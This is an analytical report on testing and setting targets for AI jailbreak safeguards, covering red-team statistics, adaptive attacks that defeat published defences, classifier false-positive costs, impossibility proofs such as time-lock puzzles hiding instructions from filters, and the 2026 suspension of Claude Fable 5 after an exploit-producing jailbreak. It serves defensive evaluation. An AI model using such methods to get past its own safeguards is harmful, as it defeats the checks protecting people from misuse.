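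Developers also tend to test, fix what the testers find, and test again. Suppose the true success rate is 0.01% and each round has 10,000 attempts. A round then has a 37% chance of being clean, meaning that no attack succeeds. Even if the fixes achieve nothing, the chance of at least one clean round in five is about 90%. A developer that stops at its first clean round and reports only that one will usually have a reassuring result to report, so readers also need to know about the earlier rounds.

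Testers also differ from real attackers in ways that can make a test overstate or understate the risk. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, model versions with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also switched off some protections so testers could examine others separately. With such help, an expert may find in hours an attack that would take a criminal weeks. Bounty hunters usually have much less help, and they may give up when the work stops paying. Real attackers can use stolen accounts, work for months and use jailbreaks that others have published.

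### Attacks designed for the finished defence

An attacker can study the safeguards after their designers finish them, so a test with attacks chosen beforehand is too easy. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human testers, and got success rates above 90% against most of them. The original tests had shown mainly that the defences stopped the attacks their designers had tried.

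Some of the defences in that study were research prototypes, but the same problem affects commercial models. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip to search for universal jailbreaks of its GPT-5.6 models. The best jailbreak hardly reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, an attacker using this jailbreak could complete 10% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. But that zero rate applies to one attack that OpenAI had already studied and fixed. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its own testing, and it expects further testing to find similar ones.

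OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives separate results for old and new attacks on a later model. Cyber jailbreaks from earlier tests no longer produced working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark, and neither did systematic variations of known attacks. But searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. If OpenAI had tested only old attacks and their variations, it would have found no successful jailbreaks.

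Old attacks can also exaggerate progress. On a fixed set of prompts about high-risk biology, tested without the production classifiers, GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. OpenAI explains that it had used other models to write prompts that would break its earlier models, so the older model was bound to do badly. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to generate Astra's training data, which makes Astra's score more convincing. That score still doesn't show how Astra would do against prompts refined on Astra itself.

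Models that did well against FAR.AI's fixed attacks are also vulnerable to automated attacks that adapt to their responses. Franco (2026), who heads the AI security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, had an attacker model revise its requests after each response from Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.8, without guidance from a human expert. The strongest method succeeded on 6.1% of harmful goals against Fable 5 and 11.5% against Opus 4.8. A panel confirmed that the tests produced 702 harmful answers from Fable 5 and 1,620 from Opus 4.8.

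FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for either model. The two results are compatible because Franco counted individual harmful answers across many kinds of harm, while FAR.AI looked for techniques that work on most requests in a weapons or cyber domain. Fable 5 could therefore pass a near-zero test for universal jailbreaks but fail one that counted single harmful answers. Failing the second test would matter most for harms where one answer is enough.

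### How long experts take

When experts keep finding jailbreaks, it is useful to measure how long each one took. The UK AI Security Institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, described a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, described an increase from ten minutes to seven hours, also over six months.

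The institute also developed jailbreaks within hours in 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports a time of about six hours for what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the institute had often developed universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours, and that these jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

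These times don't form a single trend, because the models, the kinds of misuse and the testers' access differ. In the GPT-5.6 tests, the institute could see the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and, immediately after each attempt, how the classifiers had labelled it. An attacker without this access would probably need longer. Even so, the safeguards would have missed a target of withstanding 40 hours of work by testers with this access.

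Better tools can also reduce the time it takes to find a jailbreak. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how British and American government testers used an automated system to turn a less effective jailbreak into a universal one. A tool like this may take experts months to build, but attackers who get hold of it don't have to repeat that work. The hours from starting the tool to its first success would therefore understate the time its builders need, though they might be about right for an attacker who already has the tool.

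### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer can get more information from a limited test by measuring how likely each attack was to succeed. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same harmful request might fail 999 times and succeed once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a given request gets the harmful answer its "elicitation probability". The paper uses the highest of these probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger set of requests.

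The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test request, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probability of a particular answer directly from the model.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare such a request is, then extend the line to rarer requests.

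Suppose in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% each have at least a 0.01% chance of success, and the best has a 0.1% chance. If testers try each request once, they will almost certainly see no success. But if the straight line holds, the best of 10,000 requests should succeed about 0.6% of the time, and the best of 100,000 about 2%. An attacker who found the best of the 100,000 and repeated it 50 times would have about a 65% chance of getting the answer.

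Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their combinations of test size, deployment size and model, it was that close 72% of the time. The average error was about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been far larger. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, because they make the safeguards look better than they are. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

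Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to measure but isn't the same as the chance of useful help. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the best request would work more than half the time.

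The method also assumes that requests in deployment resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues generated both sets in the same way, and none of their simulated attackers learned from a refusal, though they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. They checked forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many requests as in the test. A developer can treat a forecast of too many failures as a reason to delay a release, since an ordinary test could miss those failures. A forecast of very few is much weaker evidence that the release is safe, because an attacker may invent a kind of request that the developer never sampled.

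### What software engineers concluded in 1993

Aircraft software raised the same problem decades earlier. To support a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours through testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is roughly 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could establish rates this low.

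They also rejected the obvious workaround of having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions outvote a faulty one. If two versions each fail once in a thousand uses and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million uses. But programmers may make the same mistakes on the same difficult cases. Confirming the joint rate by testing would take about three million uses without a joint failure, so the engineers would still face the original testing problem.

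The layers of an AI safeguard can't be assumed to fail independently. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between a classifier that uses the guarded model's internal signals and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers. The lower agreement is a good reason to combine the two kinds, but it doesn't establish that their errors are independent.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose engineers know only that a program has run for t hours without failing, and initially consider every failure rate equally plausible. The chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is then t/(t+s), so the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is only one half.

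For safeguards, this means that if 1,700 hours of red teaming found no universal jailbreak, there would be a 50% chance that similar testers would find none in another 1,700 hours, and about a 9% chance that they would find none in another 17,000. Good independent reasons to trust the safeguards could justify higher odds, but the extra confidence would come from those reasons and not from the test.

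Engineers respond by claiming less for the software and using other kinds of evidence too. They can prove mathematically that some simple programs meet their specifications, and they follow strict procedures when writing and checking the rest. They also design systems so that a software fault can't cause a disaster by itself. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, for example, has a computerised system for shutting down the reactor and a separate backup that doesn't rely on software.

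Developers of AI safeguards can't yet use mathematical proof in this way, but they can also limit what they claim from testing. A developer might use red teaming only to support the claim that few skilled attackers get past its classifiers within a set time, and rely on access limits for the rest of the risk reduction.

### Reading the claim "no universal jailbreak was found"

A reader can check such a claim by asking these questions:

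- **How many requests did a jailbreak have to unlock?** Cunningham and colleagues at one point define a universal jailbreak as one that works on most of the target questions, but their main result counts only jailbreaks that work on all eight. The one high-risk vulnerability in the production system answered more than five, so it was universal by the first definition and not by the second.
- **How detailed did the answers have to be?** Their abstract refers to answers "comparable in detail" to an undefended model's, and the pass mark was half of that model's score.
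- **Did anyone find something and classify it as narrow?** Willison noted in June 2026 that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos. The company called the one behind the US government's order "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". That may be accurate, but a reader needs to know how many different requests it worked on.
- **Who found none?** Four outside companies found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, while OpenAI's own searches, which had more access to the safeguards, found new jailbreaks. A claim about one group of testers says little about the others.
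- **How many independent testers were there, and how long did they work?** Three divided by the number of testers gives a rough upper bound on the share of similar attackers who would succeed. Dividing by the number of queries gives a much lower and usually misleading figure.
- **Could the testers adapt their attacks to the finished safeguards?** If they used a fixed list, the result covers only that list. The UK AI Security Institute warned in November 2026 that the choice of attacks can also make tests of AI monitors misleading.
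- **Did the developer change anything after the test?** OpenAI updated its safeguards after the institute broke GPT-5.5, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version.
- **Who checked the answers graded as harmless?** If nobody reread a sample of them, the zero may include successes that the grader missed.
- **When did the test take place, and with what tools?** A clean result from before the latest automated attacks needs repeating with those attacks.

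## What a near-zero rate costs and whether it can be reached

A classifier scores each exchange for how likely it is to be harmful and blocks it if the score is above a cut-off. A stricter cut-off catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, so a developer that wants to miss almost no attacks has to turn away some legitimate users.

Anthropic set limits on false positives for its 2025 classifiers before it knew how much protection they would provide. Sharma and colleagues tried different cut-offs for the input and output classifiers and kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit allowed at most an extra 0.5% of blocked requests on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT. This order suits a reduction target. For a near-zero target, the developer has to start with the share of attacks it may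 miss and then find out how many honest requests the classifiers block at that level.

### Five hundred honest requests for one attack

Suppose one request in a million seeks help with a weapon. Even if a classifier catches every such request, a false positive rate of 0.05% means it blocks about 500 harmless requests for every harmful one. At 0.38%, it blocks about 3,800.

These odds depend on how common the harm is. If one request in 1,000 comes from a scammer, the 0.05% classifier blocks about 500 honest requests in every million to stop up to 1,000 harmful ones. The rarer the harm, the more honest requests the classifier blocks for each attack it stops, and the rarest harms include the weapons that most need a near-zero rate. Blocking 500 honest requests may be justified if it interrupts a plot to kill thousands of people, but not if it only prevents a single $100 fraud.

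Because attackers are rare, a developer is also limited in how it can respond to a blocked request. If it banned every user it blocked, it could ban hundreds of innocent people for each attacker. Waiting for a second or third blocked request before banning someone has limited benefit, because an innocent user such as a toxicologist may trigger the classifier every working day.

A developer can reduce the burden by using a classifier that needs little compute to pass suspicious requests to a better classifier instead of refusing them. In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the first classifier passes on about 55,000 of every million requests (5.5%), and 500 end in a refusal. The first classifier can flag requests on slight evidence because most of its mistakes only use extra computing time.

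### What Anthropic's classifiers have cost

The 2026 paper compares the refusals and computing costs of four systems:

| System | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier classifiers = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In the table, which gives the fairer comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the production system's 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which suggests a fall of almost nine-tenths. The 0.38% was an increase of about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so chance could have changed it noticeably.

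The fall in computing cost is more impressive. The 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The production system's first check is a "probe", a small calculation on signals the guarded model already produces. For one mid-sized open model, the probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. Computing cost is now a weak reason not to run such classifiers.

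Average refusal rates understate how often safeguards block specialists' legitimate questions. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder test written for experts. On ordinary users' chemistry questions, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. Safeguards that a novelist might never notice could block a quarter of a chemist's most difficult questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so a developer can avoid some of them by using more computing power.

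Better training can reduce false positives without letting more attacks through. An improved version of Anthropic's 2025 prototype refused about 1.74% of traffic, compared with the prototype's 44%, and fewer of the red teamers' saved prompts succeeded against it. This comparison favours the newer version, because the red teamers had written those prompts to beat the prototype. For the chemical weapons classifiers, adding training examples of harmless topics raised robustness by more than 40%. A classifier that recognises ordinary chemistry can apply a strict cut-off while blocking fewer harmless requests.

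### Fable 5's wide safety margin

Anthropic accepted many more false positives for Fable 5. In its launch announcement, it described the safeguards as "stricter than would be ideal" and said it expected them to frustrate some users. The safety margin was much larger than at any earlier launch, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. If an attacker gets slightly past the point where the classifier starts blocking, the model gives help that the company considers probably harmless. The attacker has to get much further to obtain dangerous help. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic argued that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then had reached only the margin or borderline requests.

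According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, Anthropic put the share of affected sessions below 5%. If a session has 20 requests and blocks occur independently, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.26% of requests, five times the rate of the production system in the table. One user reported a block in a session where they had typed only "hello!", and another complained that the model wouldn't help edit a security architect's résumé. These anecdotes don't establish a rate, but it is hard to defend treating a greeting as a borderline case.

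A block on Fable 5 harms legitimate users less than an outright refusal would, because the request goes to a less capable model. Someone who asks about a software bug still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. This makes a wide safety margin easier to justify, provided the substitute model can't give the dangerous help either.

Users also need to know when a safeguard has blocked them. Anthropic initially hid some of Fable 5's safeguards against its use in developing advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that the company apologised and made them visible after researchers objected, but warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. If users can't tell that a safeguard has wrongly weakened an answer, they can't report the mistake, and the developer will underestimate how much the safeguard hinders legitimate use.

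Fable 5 launched with almost every biology question blocked. About two months later, on 7 August 2026, Anthropic released a new classifier that, in the company's tests, sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Patients asking about lab results and doctors asking about symptoms probably benefited most.

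Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement gives no rate of missed attacks. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company made the classifier more accurate or accepted more risk. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 was unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

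### What the impossibility proofs establish

If no filter can stop every attack, even a developer willing to block most honest requests can't reach zero. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, claims to prove that every finite set of guardrails has some prompt that defeats it. Apostol Vassilev works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and a journal published the paper in May 2026. The proof adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. It goes as follows:

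1. Treat the guardrails as a checker that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of it.
2. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make a harmful prompt longer by adding harmless text.
3. Consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
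4. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of this statement for some prompt. A program could then search all prompts and proofs, shortest first, until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt.
5. The search program is short. Only the number n gets longer as n grows, and writing down one million takes just 20 bits. For a large enough n, the whole program has fewer than n bits.
6. A short program would then output a prompt that supposedly only long programs can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

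Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any policy, but this doesn't follow from the proof. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that can produce a prompt, and a filter can recognise a request for a nerve agent without determining that length. A filter with a single rule, to block everything, is also a simple counterexample, because no prompt can defeat it. A convincing impossibility result has to require that the filter let honest requests through.

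*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) includes that requirement. Its main result uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to lock but takes a long computation to open. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an innocent prompt. The model has enough time to open the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to open it, so it can't distinguish the prompt from innocent ones.

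This argument is stronger, but it applies to fewer systems. It shows, under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, that a fast prompt filter can't protect some models, though not necessarily all. Ball and colleagues admit that the models they construct behave in contrived ways, but argue that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones, as in 2016, when a thief used a flaw that had seemed theoretical to steal more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain.

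They also prove that, for any model, they can construct a similar one whose harmful answers no efficient output filter can tell from safe ones, even if the filter runs longer than the model. But this concerns cases where harm is difficult to judge, such as a business plan with subtly discriminatory effects. The result doesn't apply if a filter can easily recognise an answer as harmful, as it might with plain instructions for a known poison.

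Ball and colleagues conclude that filters can't make a model safe without access to its internal workings. This favours Anthropic's probe, which reads signals from inside the model while it works. A separate filter would receive only the locked puzzle that hides the harmful instruction. The probe might detect the instruction once the model had unlocked it, though the theory doesn't guarantee this.

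In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed earlier impossibility theorems. They concluded that arguments from the limits of logic rule out 100% guarantees of security, but that some theorems are too specific or rest on hidden assumptions that limit their use.

None of these results rules out a near-zero rate. A 128-bit cipher is safe in practice even though a key that opens it exists. Proving that a successful jailbreak exists likewise doesn't establish whether finding it takes an attacker ten minutes or ten thousand years. Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find one. In NIST's announcement, he recommends constant red teaming, continual updates and preparation for quick recovery. His aim is to make new exploits require more resources than attackers have, which is a near-zero target measured by the resources an attack takes.

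Testing therefore has to establish whether developers can reach that target. Filters have done well against bug bounty participants, but experts at the UK AI Security Institute have repeatedly broken them within hours. A developer that wants a near-zero rate against skilled attackers currently needs other protections besides filters.

### Getting close to zero without a perfect filter

**Withholding the capability.** A developer can keep a model private or block a whole subject. Recognising a virology question is much easier than judging whether the person asking is honest, so a subject-wide block can be stricter than a filter for bad intentions. Fable 5 launched with such a block on biology, which excluded students, patients and vaccine researchers along with any attackers. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts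 of snake venom. A filter that blocks work on toxins could delay the next such drug. A disguised question may still get through, so blocking a subject on a public model offers less protection than keeping the model private.

Developers can remove hazardous material from the training data. A jailbreak can't extract instructions for making a weapon from a model that never learned how to make one, and this protection remains after people download the model. But the developer has to choose what to remove before training and can't restore the knowledge for a trusted laboratory by changing a setting, which is why Sharma and colleagues consider data filtering less flexible than classifiers. They also cite evidence that "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, often leaves some behind. Removing data probably works better for specialised biology than for hacking, because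 the skills needed to find and fix flaws in a program overlap so much. A user could also supply the missing facts from elsewhere.

Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to vetted partners, and its Life Sciences Verification Program gives biology professionals access to models with more permissive safeguards. Verification takes staff and time, and it favours people with recognised employers, so an independent researcher or a small hospital's only security worker may struggle to qualify. Access can also depend on nationality. When Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, a group of US organisations got it first, while the company was still working with the government on access for international partners.

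With vetting, the risk depends largely on how often attackers get approved accounts, rather than on how often jailbreaks work. Suppose 1% of serious attackers pass the checks or steal an approved account, and half of them then get the help they want. Of the other 99%, only 0.1% get past the public safeguards. About 0.6% of all attackers succeed, five-sixths of them through approved accounts. A perfect public filter would lower that rate only to 0.5%. The developer would do better to improve its identity checks, watch approved accounts closely and give each user only the capabilities their work requires.

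**Delaying release.** Anthropic kept Mythos-level abilities from the general public for some months while it worked on safeguards, then released Fable 5 once it considered them strong enough. It estimated that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed general access by further weeks or months. A delay excludes everyone who would have used the model, including programmers and writers who never ask about biology. It only postpones the risk unless someone uses the time to reduce it, for example by improving the safeguards or repairing software that the model could attack.

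### When one more reduction costs too much

Once a risk is below its limit, developers can use ALARP's gross disproportion test to choose a classifier's cut-off, but they have to put a price on blocked requests.

Suppose a service handles a billion honest requests a year, and each blocked request costs its user $2 in lost time or a worse answer. A weapons filter and a scam filter each have three possible cut-offs. As in the earlier small example, an unprotected model would add 0.95 successful large attacks a year. Each attack kills 1,000 people, and the developer values preventing a death at $10 million. Scammers make a million attempts a year and gain $100 from each success. (All these figures are invented, except that the refusal rates match those of three different Anthropic systems.)

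| Honest requests blocked | Attackers or scam attempts that succeed | Extra cost to honest users | Extra benefit of the weapons filter | Extra benefit of the scam filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2% | Starting point | Starting point | Starting point |
| 0.38% | 1% | $6.6 million | $95 million | $1 million |
| 44% | 0.5% | $872 million | $47.5 million | $0.5 million |

For weapons, the developer should clearly move from the first cut-off to the second, because the benefit is about 14 times the cost. The third cut-off costs about 18 times its benefit, which is grossly disproportionate by most standards. For scams, even the second cut-off costs 6.6 times its benefit. If a cost five times the benefit counts as grossly disproportionate, the developer can keep the first cut-off, which is the loosest.

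The weapons result depends on a guess about how many people will attempt an attack. With ten times as many attempts, the third cut-off would cost only 1.8 times its benefit, and ALARP would seem to require a filter that blocks 44% of honest requests. Before accepting that, the developer should look for a cheaper way to get the same reduction. If 1% of requests concern the dangerous subject, reserving that subject for vetted users would block at most ten million honest requests a year. Specialists lose more from a block, but even at $20 per blocked request, this would cost at most $200 million, compared with $872 million for the stricter filter. If this restriction also brought the attackers' success rate down to 0.5%, the developer could not justify the stricter filter.

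An average cost per blocked request can obscure rare but large losses. If one in every 100,000 blocks delayed research worth $1 million, moving the weapons filter to the second cut-off would cost another $33 million. The benefits of the move would still exceed its costs, but by a factor of about 2.4 instead of 14. A developer therefore needs to know whose requests it is blocking as well as how many.

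Whether a level of protection is worth the refusals it causes can also change within months. The improved version of Anthropic's 2025 prototype stayed robust with about one twenty-fifth of the refusals, so a developer that had rejected that level of protection because it refused too many requests would have to reconsider.

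## Deciding whether a jailbreak found after release breaks the target

Somebody will probably find a jailbreak after release, however strictly a developer sets its classifiers. The developer then has to decide whether its safeguards have failed or whether this is one of the attacks it expected to succeed. In June 2026, the US government intervened before Anthropic had decided this for Claude Fable 5, and the model went offline for nearly three weeks.

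### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Its own teams, outside companies and the British and American governments had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The company still warned at launch that someone would probably find one eventually.

The first public claim of a jailbreak came almost at once. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Fable 5 apparently giving restricted information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. It said Pliny had bypassed the model's own refusals, which are separate from the classifiers. In its view, a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards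 and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack.

Amazon's finding had far greater consequences. Its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to AI Central's *Investor and Informant*, a commentator's newsletter, Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the finding on the evening of 11 June. At least five other companies also contacted the administration that Thursday and Friday.

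On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with Amazon and the government. It found that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

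Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### The government's reasons and what remains undisclosed

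Anthropic says the directive gave no specific details of the security concern, so accounts of the government's reasoning come mostly from unnamed officials. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* collects reports from several American outlets. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, because they feared users could bypass its protections. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes' notice and that nobody had informed it of a national security threat.

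Semafor reported a more serious suspicion, that a group linked to China might already have used the same jailbreak. The evidence for this is unclear. Anthropic said that White House officials had never raised the suspicion and that the company blocks access from inside China. Neither point rules out such use, and people can get around the block by disguising their location.

Jimmy Goodrich, of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, called the order "not well thought-out" in a Reuters report published by The Straits Times as *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*. He objected that it stopped even Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research. His objection is to the remedy and leaves open whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

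Amazon also had a stake in the outcome. AI Central notes that Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, hosts Anthropic's models and sells competing models, which the order didn't affect. That is a reason for someone else to check the finding, though it doesn't make the finding wrong.

Several facts that would help an outsider judge the case are missing from Anthropic's account:

- It doesn't give Amazon's prompts or the number of tries they took.
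- It doesn't specify how much guidance the weaker models received when they found the same flaws.
- It doesn't explain what the government required before lifting the order.
- It reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, considered the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but gives none of CAISI's results.

### Does every bypass count?

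The order implied a strict rule, under which a cyber safeguard has failed as soon as someone gets past it. Anthropic applies a capability rule, under which a bypass matters only if it gives attackers something they couldn't already get. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process, but it objects to recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak.

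A reasonable argument for the strict rule is that a bypass is evidence about the safeguard as well as about the answer it produced. Amazon had its result within about two days of the public release, and the same prompts applied to different code might have revealed flaws that weaker models would miss. An official who hears of the problem on Thursday evening can't determine by Friday whether they would. AI Frontiers also argues that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous in high-risk domains.

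But the strict rule can reward developers for blocking less. According to Anthropic, GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without any bypass. Under the strict rule, OpenAI's safeguards hadn't failed, because they had never tried to block the request. Fable 5's wide safety margin counted against it, since each extra harmless request that its classifiers try to block is another possible "failure". Anthropic also argues that the rule would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the UK AI Security Institute has broken every leading model it tested, which supports the claim.

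The capability rule gives a more sensible answer here, because much weaker models could find the flaws and produce the demonstration. But Anthropic's evidence for this has two gaps: the comparison covered only the answers in Amazon's report, and Haiku 4.5's ability to write one particular exploit doesn't show what the technique could get Fable 5 to do on harder code.

The exploit demonstration is also awkward for Anthropic because it looks like something the classifiers should have stopped, even if it was harmless. Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk work that Fable 5 should block, and its exception for things other models can do covers only finding flaws. Its 12 June statement mentioned only the identification of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and the exploit code appeared in its 30 June account.

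A better test would start with a set of flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker public models can't. Testers would then jailbreak Fable 5 and count how many of those flaws it finds. The bypass has released the dangerous capability if Fable 5 finds about as many as Mythos 5, but not if it does no better than Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it reports no such test. Until someone runs one, a bypass justifies an urgent investigation but is only weak grounds for recalling a model.

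### What would break each kind of target

Anthropic's stated aim was to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce. Amazon's technique was narrow as far as anyone has shown, so it didn't defeat that aim. It also wouldn't break a near-zero target for ransomware or sabotage, though it would arguably break one that covered every working exploit.

A reduction target is harder to break with a single discovery, because it concerns an average. Suppose safeguards have cut the attack success rate from 80% to 4%, and a new jailbreak then works 80% of the time. If a tenth of all attempts use it, the overall rate rises to 11.6%, and the reduction shrinks from twentyfold to about sevenfold. If only one researcher knows the technique, the rate hardly moves. A developer that tests only against its old collection of attacks won't see any change, so it has to add the new technique and estimate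 how many people use it.

| Discovery after release | Reduction target | Near-zero target |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak gives help that other public models give freely | Holds | Holds, unless the target covers that kind of help |
| A narrow jailbreak produces a harm for which one answer is enough | Holds if few people use it | Broken |
| A universal jailbreak takes less work than the safeguards should withstand | Holds while few people use it | Broken |
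| A universal jailbreak takes more work than that, and its finder keeps it confidential | Holds | Holds for the moment, but the developer needs to fix it before others get it |
| A universal jailbreak is on a public forum | Broken if enough people use it | Broken, however long the finder worked |

The fourth row is the hardest to judge. If the finder spent 300 hours on a jailbreak and the developer promised that its safeguards would withstand 100, the developer has kept its promise. That stops being true once someone else gets the prompt, because they can use it without spending those hours.

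### Two scales for rating severity

Software companies already rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters add up scores on four axes:

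- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Output that an expert has to sort through for the few useful parts scores lower.
- **Breadth** is the number of different tasks or targets the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
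- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

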